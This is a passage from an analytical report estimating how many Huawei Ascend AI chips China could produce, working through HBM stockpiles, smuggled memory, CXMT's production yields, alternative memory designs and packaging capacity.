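| 80% | 90% | 410,000 |
| 70% | 70% | 36,000 |
| 90% | 90% | 556,000 |

None of these values is extreme. The 75 percent packaging yield that CSIS heard for the 910C would leave 215,000.

Sales by Huawei's rivals offer a rough test of the 80 percent share, which leaves 2.6 million stacks for everyone else. According to Epoch AI's chip sales data, Cambricon sold about 25,000 of its Siyuan 590 chips in 2024 and 110,000 in 2025, each with 80 GB of HBM. If that means five 16 GB stacks, and packaging losses were the same as Huawei's, Cambricon used:

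135,000 × 5 ÷ 80% = about 840,000 stacks

The other 1.8 million stacks must have gone to companies like Baidu or stayed in storage. Cambricon certainly had a reason to save some, because the 300,000 advanced chips it hopes to deliver in 2026 would need about 1.9 million stacks at the same rate. Even 10 percent of the stockpile would have covered Cambricon's sales in both years, so if Huawei's rivals did not save much, Huawei's share was probably higher than 80 percent.

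Estimates also differ on how many chips Huawei made in 2025. Epoch AI's best estimate for that year is about 200,000 910Bs and 600,000 910Cs, which implies that its subtraction also includes roughly 100,000 910Bs and 10,000 910Cs from late 2024. The research firm Bernstein estimated 350,000 of each for 2025. Bernstein's figures would raise the remainder from 280,000 to 455,000, because they include fewer 910Cs, which need twice as much memory as 910Bs. SemiAnalysis's figures of 152,000 910Bs and 653,000 910Cs would lower it to about 250,000.

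A lower estimate of 2025 output leaves more memory for 2026, so the two-year total changes less than the figure for either year. Combining Bernstein's estimate of 2025 output with Epoch AI's estimate of the memory left for 2026 would omit enough memory for 175,000 chips.

### When the stock ran out

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to run short by the end of the year as its foreign HBM ran out, although the introduction to the same article puts the bottleneck in 2026. Epoch AI models the stock as running out during 2026. Its estimate of 2025 output implies that Huawei was using about 7 million stacks a year, or 580,000 a month. At that rate, the remaining 2.8 million would have lasted just under five months, until late May 2026.

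The two forecasts may differ because they interpret the 13 million differently. Epoch AI treats it as a stock that existed when the controls arrived, so it subtracts only the chips made from late 2024 onwards. Patel and colleagues describe it as the number of stacks China "has procured", which suggests a running total. In that case, the memory in Huawei's earlier 2024 chips came out of the 13 million too. Epoch AI's sales data give SemiAnalysis's count for 2024 as 450,000 910Bs and about 50,000 910Cs:

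2024: 450,000 × 4 + 50,000 × 8 = 2.20 million stacks

2025: 152,000 × 4 + 653,000 × 8 = 5.83 million stacks

total use at 80% packaging yield: 8.03 million ÷ 0.80 = 10.0 million stacks

That is almost all of Huawei's 10.4 million, and it would have left enough for only about 36,000 more 910Cs at the end of 2025, as SemiAnalysis predicted. The match may be partly coincidence, since the 80 percent share and the 80 percent yield are Epoch AI's assumptions. But subtracting all of Epoch AI's estimated 2024 output (400,000 910Bs and 50,000 910Cs) would also reduce its own remainder from 280,000 to 90,000. The start date of the count therefore affects the result more than a ten-point error in Huawei's share or the packaging yield.

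Evidence from 2026 suggests that Huawei still had at least some of the memory. In February, AI Frontiers still described the company as relying mainly on stockpiled Samsung HBM. In September, Reuters reported that the price of a 910C board had risen from about 90,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 110,000. Customers could evidently still buy 910Cs, though some may have been made in 2025. Neither report helps to choose between 90,000 and 280,000.

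### Estimates of smuggled memory

Some foreign HBM has continued to reach China since the controls took effect. Reuters's sources said that Chinese chipmakers had come to rely increasingly on grey-market supplies. No one has published a count. The two distributors whose revenue Epoch AI searches for unexplained jumps are CoAsia and Faraday, which analysts suspect of involvement. It treats anything above each company's normal revenue as sales of smuggled memory:

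smuggled gigabytes = (revenue − baseline revenue) ÷ $15 per GB

Epoch AI then assumes that 80 percent of this memory goes to Huawei, in line with Huawei's share of the AI computing power that Chinese designers produce. The result is enough for about 150,000 910Cs in 2025 and 80,000 of the 96 GB 950DTs in 2026. Working backwards through the assumptions shows how much unusual revenue those chips represent:

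2025: 150,000 × 128 GB ÷ 0.80 packaging yield ÷ 0.80 share = 30 million GB, or $450 million

2026: 80,000 × 96 GB ÷ 0.80 ÷ 0.80 = 12 million GB, or $180 million

The 2025 figure is small enough to be possible. Epoch AI's component data show that the four big American designers used about 90 percent of the $35 billion HBM market that year, leaving around $3.5 billion for all other buyers. Smuggled memory worth $450 million would have been about an eighth of that remainder.

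The smuggled memory also raises Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 from 280,000 910Cs to 430,000. The model assumes that Huawei used the memory smuggled in 2025 in that year's chips, which saved an equal amount of its stockpile for 2026. More than a third of the 910Cs in the 2026 estimate therefore depend on the revenue method.

Some of those chips may appear in the estimate twice. SemiAnalysis's total of 13 million includes 1.6 million stacks from other suppliers and other methods of shipment. If these include memory that arrived after the controls, adding a separate amount for smuggling in 2025 counts it again. In the worst case, the double count would be:

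1,600,000 × 80% share ÷ 8 × 80% yield = 128,000 chips

The 430,000 would then fall to about 300,000.

Revenue is also a poor measure of smuggling for other reasons. A distributor's sales can jump because prices rise or because it wins a large legal order. Faraday has denied breaking export rules and says it has no ties to Huawei, according to TechRadar's *Smugglers are reportedly soldering top-tier HBM onto deliberately useless processors*. The method also misses any supply that doesn't pass through these two companies. By September 2025, Patel and colleagues believed this flow had stopped, because revenue had returned to normal, but they thought there could be other sources. If revenue stayed normal in 2026, the formula would give zero for that year, however much memory arrived by other routes.

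Even a correct sales figure would overstate the number of chips if some of the memory is unusable. *Huawei tells some clients to source their own HBM, report says* (Stan, 2026) summarises an investigation by the technology news site The Information, which found that many smuggled stacks crack or warp before use. It gave no failure rate, so there is no basis for deciding how much to reduce the estimate.

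### What a stack costs

The $15 per gigabyte in Epoch AI's formula is close to the normal price of HBM. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) values the 7 million stacks of December 2024 at about $1.4 billion, or $200 each. For a 16 GB stack, that is $12.50 per gigabyte.

Prices in China have since moved far from that level. A Shenzhen broker told The Information in November 2026 that one unit of HBM3E cost about $4,000, compared with "several hundred dollars" a year earlier. TechRadar gives the $4,000 as the price of a stack. HBM3E stacks commonly hold 24 or 36 GB:

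| Size of stack | Price at $15 per GB | Price per GB at $4,000 a stack |
|---|---|---|
| 24 GB | $360 | $167 |
| 36 GB | $540 | $111 |

The assumed price fits the broker's figure for late 2025 well but is too low for late 2026 by a factor of 7 to 11. If the two companies' revenue reflected the $4,000 price throughout 2026, the same $180 million would have bought memory for about 7,000 to 11,000 950DTs instead of 80,000.

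That is an extreme case, because the formula needs the price the two companies charged, while the broker was describing what buyers pay in Shenzhen after every intermediary has taken a profit. Prices also rose during the year, so $4,000 is too high for the earlier months. The correct divisor for 2026 probably lies between the two prices, so 80,000 is more likely too high than too low for the revenue observed. Epoch AI calls $15 "very conservative" when it estimates what a much larger smuggling operation would cost in 2028. A low price is conservative there because it understates the cost, but in the revenue formula it overstates the number of chips.

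The $4,000 price comes from one anonymous broker, but other evidence is consistent with it. Reuters's sources said that grey-market HBM typically costs several times what buyers outside China pay, and that a 950DT card costs more than 250,000 yuan, or about $37,000. Four 24 GB stacks at $4,000 each would cost $16,000, or 43 percent of the card's price, which is high but leaves room for the other parts and a profit. Epoch AI had assumed a price of around $20,000 for the same chip, and the memory alone would cost four-fifths of that.

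The rise in prices does not necessarily mean that the stockpile is exhausted, because HBM became scarce worldwide in the same period. Epoch AI estimates that the four American designers used about 97 percent of global supply in the last quarter of 2025, although it considers that quarter's figure especially uncertain. The broker was also quoting prices for HBM3E, while the stockpile is mostly HBM2E. Chinese companies could bid up the price of the newer type even if Huawei still had plenty of the older one.

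### Customers who supply their own memory

The Information also reported that Huawei had asked some 960DT customers to supply their own HBM, and had told some customers the chip would run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory. Both Korean companies told the publication that they comply with export rules, and SK Hynix said it had not supplied Huawei since 2020. These statements don't contradict the report, because memory can change hands several times after its maker sells it.

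TechRadar objected that the report relied heavily on anonymous dealers and gave no shipment volumes, seizures or company names. The Information itself said that the full extent of the smuggling was unclear. Without volumes, the report can't support an estimate of output. The request suggests that Huawei expects to have less memory than it needs for the 960DT, but it would make sense whether the company was short by 10,000 chips or by 500,000.

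Price gives some idea of what Huawei is asking. The 960DT's reported 288 GB would take eight 36 GB stacks or twelve 24 GB stacks:

8 × $4,000 = $32,000 per chip

12 × $4,000 = $48,000 per chip

A customer that wanted 10,000 chips would need 80,000 to 120,000 good memory stacks, worth $320 million to $480 million, before allowing for packages that fail. Large internet companies could afford that, but it is much less certain that they could find enough good stacks, and buying that many would probably push the price up further.

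If customers do supply memory in large amounts, estimates based on Huawei's own stocks and purchases will miss it. But adding that memory to a national estimate of smuggled HBM would count it twice, because the customers buy from the same grey market as Huawei and Cambricon. The arrangement increases China's AI chip output only if customers can obtain memory that no Chinese chip designer would otherwise have bought. It could still increase Huawei's share of that output, which would make Epoch AI's assumption of 80 percent too low for 2027.

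## Memory made in China and chips that avoid HBM

As the foreign stockpile runs down, Ascend output depends on how much HBM Chinese companies can make and on how many chips Huawei can build without it. Estimates of Chinese HBM output in 2026 range from about 1.4 million to 7 million stacks. The number of chips built without HBM depends almost entirely on one product, the Ascend 950PR.

### From DRAM wafers to stacks

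HBM begins as DRAM wafers. Once the circuits and the metal-filled holes are in place, the memory maker tests the dies, then thins and cuts the wafer. It or a packaging company bonds 8 or 12 good dies on top of a base die, which passes data between the stack and the logic die. Korean makers do all of this themselves, while CXMT can hand its wafers to companies like JCET and Tongfu. Patel and colleagues say these companies are building capacity for the stacking steps.

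stacks = wafers × dies per wafer × die yield ÷ dies per stack × stacking yield

Stacking yield is the share of stacks that work after bonding. If each layer bonds successfully with probability p, and one failure ruins the stack, the stacking yield for n layers is pⁿ. Small losses therefore add up quickly:

| Success rate per layer | 8 layers | 12 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 92% | 89% |
| 98% | 85% | 78% |
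| 95% | 66% | 54% |
| 90% | 43% | 28% |

*China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026), another SemiAnalysis study, gives the most detailed published yield estimates for CXMT. For eight-layer HBM3, it models a die yield of 35 percent and a stacking yield of 70 percent, or about 25 percent overall. A 70 percent stacking yield over eight layers means each layer succeeds 95.6 percent of the time. At the same rate, the stacking yield for 12 layers would be 59 percent.

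The conversion below uses those yields and the 111,000 wafers that CXMT would have started early enough for chips finished in 2026 if it ramped up steadily.

| Step | Calculation | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM wafers | | 111,000 | Modelled |
| Dies per wafer | 120 mm² per die | 528 | Assumed die area |
| Good dies per wafer | 528 × 35% | 185 | Modelled yield |
| Stacks started per wafer | 185 ÷ 8 | 23 | Eight layers |
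| Good stacks per wafer | 23 × 70% | 16 | Modelled yield |
| Good stacks in the year | 111,000 × 16 | 1.8 million | Modelled |

The die area is the least certain input because CXMT hasn't published it. A 160 mm² die would cut the result to about 12 stacks per wafer, or 1.3 million stacks for the year. The calculation also assumes that CXMT has enough base dies, which come from separate wafers.

Wang and colleagues' figures imply that CXMT loses more HBM output to low DRAM die yield than to stacking, although they call stacking the major obstacle. Raising the die yield from 35 to 50 percent would increase output by 43 percent, as much as eliminating all stacking losses.

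Later reporting gives some support for the overall figure. In Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026), two people familiar with the matter put CXMT's HBM3E yield at 20 to 30 percent, against around 70 percent at SK Hynix. HBM3E is harder to make than HBM3, so a similar yield would suggest that CXMT had improved slightly since the summer. But Reuters defines yield as the share of chips that meet specifications, and "chips" could mean dies or finished stacks. If the reported yield covers only the stacking step, and 35 percent of dies work, the overall yield is about 9 percent and output falls by almost two-thirds.

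The number of layers in each stack affects output as much as the yield does. Huawei lists the 950DT with 144 GB or 96 GB of memory at the same bandwidth. Epoch AI infers that the smaller version has four stacks of eight dies and the larger one four stacks of twelve. It assumes that Huawei will ship the 96 GB version in 2026, because CXMT is more likely to be able to make the shorter stacks. With 12 layers, the 185 good dies from one wafer would make 15 stacks, of which 9 would work. The wafers that supply 240,000 of the 96 GB chips would therefore supply only about 134,000 of the 144 GB chips.

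### How many wafers go to HBM

The table shows the SemiAnalysis wafer path that Epoch AI uses, Wang and colleagues' estimate of CXMT's total capacity, and the share of CXMT's HBM that Epoch AI assumes Huawei will get. The first two columns of figures are year-end rates.

| Year | HBM wafers a month (modelled) | All DRAM wafers a month (modelled) | HBM's share | Huawei's share of the HBM (assumed) |
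|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5,000 | 265,000 | 2% | – |
| 2026 | 30,000 | 350,000 | 9% | 75% |
| 2027 | 55,000 | 420,000 | 13% | 70% |
| 2028 | 100,000 | 500,000 | 20% | 65% |

The estimate of total capacity is firmer. Citrini Research also expects about 350,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT close to matching Micron's memory capacity in 2026, research claims*. CXMT's choice of how many of those wafers to use for HBM is a business decision, and the business case for HBM is currently poor. Ordinary DRAM yields more than three times as many bits per wafer as HBM and earns a higher margin. CXMT's operating margin reached about 70 percent in the first quarter of 2026, almost entirely on ordinary memory. Its share listing prospectus doesn't mention HBM.

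Wang and colleagues nevertheless forecast a steep rise because they expect the government to press CXMT to make more HBM, so the 30,000 figure depends partly on a prediction about government policy. CXMT has more than enough capacity to exceed it, at least in wafers. In 2025, Patel and colleagues thought China could make tens of millions of HBM stacks with less than half of its DRAM capacity, though CXMT had not yet installed the tools to convert its ordinary DRAM lines.

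Most of the growth comes after 2026. If wafer starts grow steadily between the year-end rates and a wafer takes five months to become a finished chip, CXMT would start 111,000 wafers early enough for chips finished in 2026, 385,000 for 2027 and 726,000 for 2028. At the yields in the worked example, those wafers would make 1.8 million, 6.2 million and 11.7 million stacks.

Epoch AI also assumes that XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and sells all of it to Huawei. XMC belongs to the flash-memory maker YMTC, and Citrini says the government wants CXMT to share its DRAM technology with XMC and two other companies, JHICC and SwaySure. XMC still contributes little to the 2026 estimate. Huawei gets 75 percent of CXMT's output, plus an amount from XMC equal to 10 percent of CXMT's output. XMC therefore supplies 0.10 ÷ 0.85, or 12 percent, of Huawei's Chinese HBM, enough for about 28,000 of the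 240,000 chips.

Huawei's 75 percent share may be too high. Alibaba, a major CXMT customer that owns nearly 4 percent of the company, designs AI chips through its subsidiary T-Head. EconoTimes' *CXMT Starts Limited HBM3E Production* (2026) reports that T-Head and Cambricon received HBM3E samples in October. If Huawei got only half of CXMT's output, the 240,000 would fall to about 170,000. China's total AI chip output would change much less, because other designers would use the memory.

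### Two million stacks or seven million

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, which they said would be enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs. But each 910C uses eight stacks, so 2 million would cover only 250,000, even if no packages failed. The Substrate, an online publication, gives a figure of about 7 million stacks for 2026.

Epoch AI states its result in chips, but its assumptions imply a number of stacks. Assuming that 80 percent of packages work:

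Huawei's stacks: 240,000 × 4 ÷ 0.80 = 1.2 million

CXMT's output: 1.2 million ÷ 0.85 = 1.4 million

with XMC's tenth added: about 1.55 million

The gap between 1.4 million and 2 million is mostly a matter of stack size. A 910C uses 16 GB stacks, while the 96 GB 950DT uses 24 GB stacks:

Patel and colleagues: 2.0 million × 16 GB = 32 million GB

Epoch AI, CXMT only: 1.4 million × 24 GB = 34 million GB

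The two estimates are therefore nearly equal in gigabytes. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's wafer figures, so the agreement is weaker evidence than two independent estimates would be. The number of chips this memory can supply also depends heavily on the model. Before packaging losses, two million stacks are enough for 250,000 910Cs or 500,000 950DTs. The higher figure assumes that the stacks are fast and large enough for the 950DT, the newer chip.

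Stack size can't explain the 7 million. The next table shows the overall yield, from die to finished stack, that each estimate would need for three counts of CXMT's 2026 wafers. It assumes the same 528 dies per wafer and eight dies per stack, so a wafer would give 66 stacks at 100% yield.

| Estimate | 360,000 wafers: the year-end rate all year | 210,000 wafers: steady growth | 111,000 wafers: steady growth and a five-month delay |
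|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 million (implied by Epoch AI) | 6% | 10% | 19% |
| 2 million (Patel and colleagues) | 8% | 14% | 27% |
| 7 million (The Substrate) | 29% | 51% | 96% |

Making 7 million stacks from the wafers that could have become chips in 2026 would require a yield of 96 percent, far above SK Hynix's 70 percent. CXMT could make 7 million only if it ran at 30,000 HBM wafers a month from January, gave HBM many more wafers than SemiAnalysis thinks, or reached a much higher yield than any report suggests. If the estimate counts stacks when they leave the memory line, the middle column is a fairer comparison, because part of the five months is spent packaging the chip. Even then, the yield would have to be 51 percent, about twice what CXMT seems to achieve.

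Seven million stacks is much closer to the 6.2 million that the same wafer path gives for 2027. It could be a reasonable estimate of the annual rate China might soon reach, but it is much too high for the HBM in chips finished during 2026.

### What CXMT was making in late 2026

CXMT's reported progress suggests that even 1.4 million may be too high. In October 2025, DIGITIMES reported that the company had sent HBM3 samples to Huawei and planned to mass-produce the memory in 2026. Mujtaba later reported in *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* that the schedule had slipped to the second half of 2026. In June 2026, Wang and colleagues thought CXMT was still struggling to make eight-layer HBM3 reliably and might skip it for HBM3E.

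The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* was the first report that CXMT had begun making small quantities of HBM3E. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* calls this risk production, meaning early runs on a process not yet fully proven, and says mass production could follow in 2027. At the end of October, Reuters expected limited production to begin within two months. In late November, Downing found no Chinese company making HBM in volume. By 7 December, limited production had begun, according to EconoTimes.

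These reports are hard to square with a ramp that was supposed to be well under way by the spring. CXMT would have had to start 86,000 of the 111,000 wafers in the conversion between January and July 2026. If it instead stayed at 5,000 wafers a month until the end of June and only then began to expand at the planned pace, it would have started about 61,000 of the 111,000 in time, and the number of 950DTs would fall from 240,000 to roughly 130,000.

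But Huawei is evidently getting HBM from somewhere. A cluster of 950DTs began operating in November, and Downing notes that Huawei ships its own HBM without naming a source. The reports about CXMT mostly concern industry-standard HBM3E, which it has offered to several chip designers. Huawei's memory may be a separate, custom product that CXMT, XMC or a factory linked to Huawei makes without disclosing it. Wang and colleagues expect Huawei and CXMT to produce custom HBM together. Alternatively, the first 950DTs may contain smuggled memory.

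"In volume" is also a loose term. An output of 1.4 million stacks a year is under 120,000 a month, while Samsung shipped 7 million to China in December 2024 alone. A reporter comparing CXMT with Samsung could reasonably call CXMT's output negligible, even if it were enough for a few hundred thousand Ascends. Without a named supplier or a teardown of a 950DT, 240,000 seems better treated as a high estimate for 2026 than as a central one.

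### The 950PR and its memory

Huawei can avoid the HBM shortage by using memory that is easier to make. The main alternatives are LPDDR, the low-power memory in phones and laptops, and GDDR, the memory in graphics cards. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues dismissed both as too slow for large-scale use of leading language models and for modern reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by generating many answers and having them scored. Later that month, Huawei announced the 950PR, with a reported target of 750,000 units in 2026.

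Huawei describes the chip's HiBL memory as a type of HBM, and 东方财富网's *华为将在ISSCC 2027展示自研HBM、逻辑堆叠等技术* (2026) likewise says that the whole 950 series already carries Huawei's own HBM. Epoch AI has several reasons for thinking that HiBL is closer to LPDDR:

- The 950PR was in mass production in the first quarter of 2026, when CXMT made very little HBM but a lot of LPDDR.
- Its bandwidth is 1.6 terabytes a second, half that of the 910C, which has the same 128 GB of memory.
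- A picture that is said to show the chip has large memory modules above and below the logic dies, apparently too far away for HBM's short, dense wiring.

The picture is unconfirmed, and low bandwidth alone could mean a cheap, slow kind of HBM. The size of the order is stronger evidence. With 80 percent packaging yield, 750,000 chips need:

750,000 × 128 GB ÷ 0.80 = 120 million GB

That is more than three times the 37 million GB of HBM that Epoch AI's assumptions imply for CXMT and XMC together. If HiBL were ordinary HBM, Huawei could not come close to its target with Chinese memory. The Chinese reports probably repeat Huawei's description, so they add little evidence for the opposing view.

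Epoch AI also raises a middle possibility, that CXMT may have designed a custom memory for Huawei that shares some features of HBM but follows no industry standard. An estimate of output depends more on how the memory is made than on what it is called. If HiBL also needs holes through the silicon and precise stacking, it competes with the 950DT's memory for the same equipment, and every additional 950PR could mean fewer 950DTs. If it is closer to LPDDR, the two chips draw on largely separate supplies.

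Making this much LPDDR would take less than 3 percent of CXMT's average capacity in 2026. In the worked example, an HBM wafer gives about 390 GB of finished 24 GB stacks. If a wafer of ordinary DRAM gives three times as much, about 1,160 GB, then 120 million GB would take 103,000 wafers a year, or 8,600 a month. Making the same amount of memory as HBM would take about 26,000 wafers a month.

Price is a bigger problem, because ordinary DRAM is scarce too. Wang and colleagues expected DRAM prices to double in 2026, with supply short of demand worldwide. Reuters reports that Huawei, Cambricon and two other Chinese designers raised their AI chip prices by 20 to 50 percent in September, as memory costs made it harder to increase production. Huawei can probably get the memory for 750,000 chips if it pays enough, so a shortage of logic dies or packaging is more likely to limit 950PR output.

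### What the slower memory costs

The 950PR is designed for prefill, the first of the two stages in which a language model answers a request. In prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once, so it uses each parameter it reads from memory for thousands of tokens (the pieces of text that a model works with). In the second stage, decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time, and the chip has to read the parameters again for each token.

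The specifications show how much this matters. Both 950 chips perform about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second. An 8-bit parameter takes up one byte, and the chip performs two operations with it for each token, a multiplication and an addition. To keep its arithmetic units busy, each chip therefore has to use every parameter it reads for at least this many tokens:

950PR: 1,000 trillion ÷ 1.6 trillion ÷ 2 = about 313 tokens

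950DT: 1,000 trillion ÷ 4 trillion ÷ 2 = 125 tokens

A prompt of a few thousand tokens easily meets either requirement. In decode, a chip serving a single user produces only one token each time it reads the parameters. If each token requires reading 40 GB of parameters, the 950PR can generate at most 40 tokens a second and the 950DT at most 100. Serving many users at once helps, because each read of the parameters then produces a token for every user. But the chip also has to read each conversation's stored context separately, which uses more bandwidth.

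Patel and colleagues were therefore largely right about decode, and about reinforcement learning, which consists mostly of generating text. They underestimated how useful it would be to run the two stages on different chips. 王 (2026) writes in *华为定制HBM方案曝光* that Huawei also intends HiBL for recommendation systems, which choose what users see in shops and social media feeds. The approach isn't unique to China. Epoch AI compares the 950PR to Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000, which uses GDDR and has the same bandwidth and similar computing speed.

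The 950PR is still most useful alongside chips with faster memory that can handle decode. In Epoch AI's mix for 2026, Huawei makes 750,000 950PRs and the same number of chips with HBM, of which 430,000 are 910Cs built with memory from the foreign stockpile and memory smuggled in 2025. Without that foreign memory, there would be far fewer chips with HBM for each 950PR. Customers could still run decode on 950PRs, but they would need more of them to reach the same speed.

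Huawei does not seem to consider the 950PR a long-term solution. According to Epoch AI, the specifications in Huawei's roadmap to 2029 show no plan to keep using slower memory, though a severe shortage could change that.

### Huawei's own memory designs

The 950DT's HiZQ 2.0 is the more demanding of Huawei's two memories. It provides 4 terabytes a second from four stacks, or 1 terabyte a second per stack. A standard HBM3 stack provides about 0.8 terabytes a second over 1,024 data lines, each carrying up to 6.4 billion bits a second. A stack with the same number of lines would need 7.8 billion bits a second on each to reach 1 terabyte a second. That may be difficult for CXMT, since one of Reuters' sources said that CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 in tests.

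A custom design can avoid the problem by using more lines and running each one more slowly. A Huawei team in Shenzhen plans to present such a design at the International Solid-State Circuits Conference (ISSCC) in San Francisco. The draft programme schedules the paper for 16 February 2027, according to IT之家's *华为将在ISSCC 2027展示五层混合键合HBM、逻辑芯片3D堆叠等先进技术* (2026). The paper's title describes a custom stack of five wafers with 4,096 data lines in 64 channels. That is twice as many lines and channels as the newer HBM4 standard, which has 2,048 lines and 32 channels, according to すまほん!!'s *米規制で入手しにくい部品を自前で。ファーウェイ、AI用メモリー「HBM」新設計* (2026). With 4,096 lines, a stack could provide 1 terabyte a second with each line carrying only 2 billion bits a second.

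The stack also contains memory controllers, which usually sit on the logic die. Moving them off that die would leave more of SMIC's silicon for computing. Nvidia plans something similar for its custom HBM.

The manufacturing method is more ambitious. Most HBM uses tiny solder bumps to connect its layers. Hybrid bonding joins copper pads directly, which allows many more connections in the same area. 王 cites an August article by SK Hynix that expects large-scale use of hybrid bonding only with HBM4E or HBM5, the generations after HBM4. Huawei's design also bonds whole wafers before cutting them, so the manufacturer can't discard bad dies first. If the five wafers had the same die yield and nobody could repair a faulty die, the share of good stacks would be:

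90% die yield: 0.90⁵ = 59%

70% die yield: 0.70⁵ = 17%

35% die yield: 0.35⁵ = 0.5%

At the 35 percent yield that Wang and colleagues model for CXMT's HBM dies, the method would waste almost all of the dies. Actual results should be better, because memory dies normally include spare circuits that can replace faulty ones, and Huawei could design the stack to tolerate some defects. YMTC already uses hybrid bonding for flash memory, and according to Epoch AI, export controls don't cover the machines that bond wafers. The difficulty is therefore more likely to be making DRAM wafers with enough good dies than bonding them.

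Some coverage claims more than the evidence supports. Huawei's design is itself a form of HBM and needs a source of DRAM wafers, though Peddie's headline says that Huawei claims to have "designed its way around HBM". TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026) notes that the original Bloomberg report did not establish how close the technology is to commercial production. 王 says it is also unclear whether the design is connected to the memory planned for Ascend chips.

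ISSCC papers normally include measurements from working silicon, so the presentation will probably show that Huawei has made at least a few samples. It is unlikely to give the number of wafers, the yield or the manufacturer's capacity, the figures needed to estimate volume. Presenting at the conference does not imply mass production either. Yicai Global's *Huawei, CXMT Challenge South Korean Rivals in Advanced Memory Chip Research* (2026) reports that CXMT will also present research there, alongside Samsung and SK Hynix, yet CXMT has only just started limited production of HBM3E.

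Huawei will need much more HBM in 2027 whether or not this design is ready. The 960DT reportedly has 288 GB, three times as much as the smaller 950DT. Epoch AI expects Chinese memory to supply 240,000 950DTs in 2026. The same amount of memory would supply only about 80,000 960DTs.

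## Packaging capacity and packaging losses

A packaging plant has to join the logic dies and HBM stacks before Huawei has a chip to sell. An estimate needs both the number of packages that plants can start and the share that work, two figures that are easy to confuse.

### How a plant joins logic and memory

The usual method has the trade name 2.5D, because the dies sit side by side on an interposer and not on top of one another. Chen and Li (2025), in *核心新股周巡礼系列 9*, a broker's digest of the prospectus of the Chinese packaging company SJ Semiconductor, describe the main processes. A typical sequence is:

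1. A factory etches deep holes into a silicon wafer, fills them with copper, polishes the surface and adds fine wiring. This wafer will become the interposers.
2. The packaging plant forms tiny metal bumps on the logic wafer, with coarser versions of the tools that chip factories use.
3. It touches probes to every logic die to find the faulty ones, then thins the wafer and saws it up. The HBM stacks arrive already tested.
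4. A machine places the good dies and stacks on the interposer wafer, and heat melts the solder in the bumps. The plant then fills the gaps with resin.
5. The plant grinds the back of the interposer wafer until the copper shows, saws the wafer into separate assemblies and mounts each one on a substrate, a small circuit board with wider-spaced connections.
6. It tests the finished package.

From the fourth step on, a fault can ruin parts that worked on their own. Each part has thousands of bumps, and a few bad joints can disable it. The silicon and the substrate also expand by different amounts when they heat up, which can bend the assembly and crack the solder. Once the resin has set, the plant usually can't remove and reuse the good parts. One badly attached memory stack can therefore force Huawei to scrap two good logic dies and seven other good stacks.

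Small error rates compound in packaging, as they do in stacking memory. A 910C has ten parts to attach, so if failures are independent, a packaging yield of 80 percent means that each attachment succeeds 97.8 percent of the time (0.978¹⁰ = 0.80).

### What the assumed yields do to the estimates

The standard example is the 2 million HBM stacks that Patel and colleagues expected from CXMT in 2026. If memory is the binding constraint, the number of 910Cs is 2,000,000 ÷ 8 × packaging yield:

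| Source of the yield | Packaging yield | 910Cs from 2 million stacks | Good stacks lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis's conversion | No visible loss | 250,000 | 0 |
| Epoch AI (assumed) | 80% | 200,000 | 400,000 |
| CSIS (reported by industry sources) | 75% | 187,500 | 500,000 |
| The Substrate (assumed) | 70% | 175,000 | 600,000 |

The highest result is 43 percent above the lowest, although all four start from the same memory.

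SemiAnalysis probably expects some packages to fail, since Patel and colleagues write that their yield estimates for Chinese packaging are below those of leading foreign companies such as ASE and Amkor. But their conversion of the foreign stockpile into 910Cs doesn't subtract packaging losses either. They may include these losses in their detailed model and leave them out of these round numbers. Or the 2 million may already exclude stacks lost in packaging, in which case subtracting another 20 percent would count the loss twice.

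CSIS's 75 percent is the only one of these yields attributed to people in the industry, and it dates from March 2025. Yields normally improve as plants gain experience, so 80 percent is a reasonable assumption for the 910C in 2026. That assumption is less certain for the 950DT, a new package with a different memory, but Epoch AI uses 80 percent for that chip too.

### What is known about capacity

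SJ Semiconductor matters most for this question because it had about 85 percent of mainland China's 2.5D packaging revenue in 2024, according to Chen and Li. SMIC and JCET founded it in 2014. *Why SJ Semiconductor matters in China's race to build home-grown AI chips* (The Star, 2026) explains that SMIC sold its stake in 2021, a move widely seen as an attempt to protect SJ Semiconductor from US restrictions, but that the two companies still work closely together. Wang's *SJ Semiconductor advances 3D packaging as key Huawei partner*, in the trade publication DIGITIMES, calls the company a key Huawei partner and reports the completion of its third plant in Jiangyin.

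The prospectus describes two projects, one that would add 16,000 wafers a month of multi-chip packaging and another that would add 4,000 wafers a month for stacking dies vertically, which the Ascend chips of 2026 don't need. Li (2026), in *盛合晶微（688820.SH） 新股覆盖研究*, puts the cost at 11.4 billion yuan and the investment period at three years for each. The company raised about 5 billion yuan when it listed in April 2026, according to TrendForce's *China OSAT SJ Semiconductor Reportedly Raises RMB 5B in IPO* (2026). The larger project has been on Jiangsu province's list of major projects since 2023, so part of it may already be running. Both capacity figures are additions to existing lines, so they don't give the company's total capacity in 2025 or 2026.

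There is less public information about the other plants. Patel and colleagues give no figures for the memory-stacking capacity that JCET and Tongfu are building. They say that Huawei wants to own its packaging as well as its logic and memory production. Huawei publishes no capacity figures for any packaging lines of its own or at companies linked to it.

Total revenue is a poor proxy for 2.5D packaging capacity. JCET, Tongfu and Huatian together earned 74 billion yuan in 2024, about 16 times as much as SJ Semiconductor, but nearly all of it came from other kinds of packaging. SJ Semiconductor's multi-chip packaging services, which are mainly 2.5D, brought in 1.96 billion yuan that year. If that was 85 percent of the mainland 2.5D market, all other companies combined earned about 350 million yuan from it.

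Adding up the companies' capacities could also count some packages twice. Li notes that some traditional assembly companies do only the last stage of multi-chip packaging, mounting the assembly on its substrate. If SJ Semiconductor joins the dies to the interposer and another company does the mounting, each chip uses capacity at both companies.

### Whether packaging limits output

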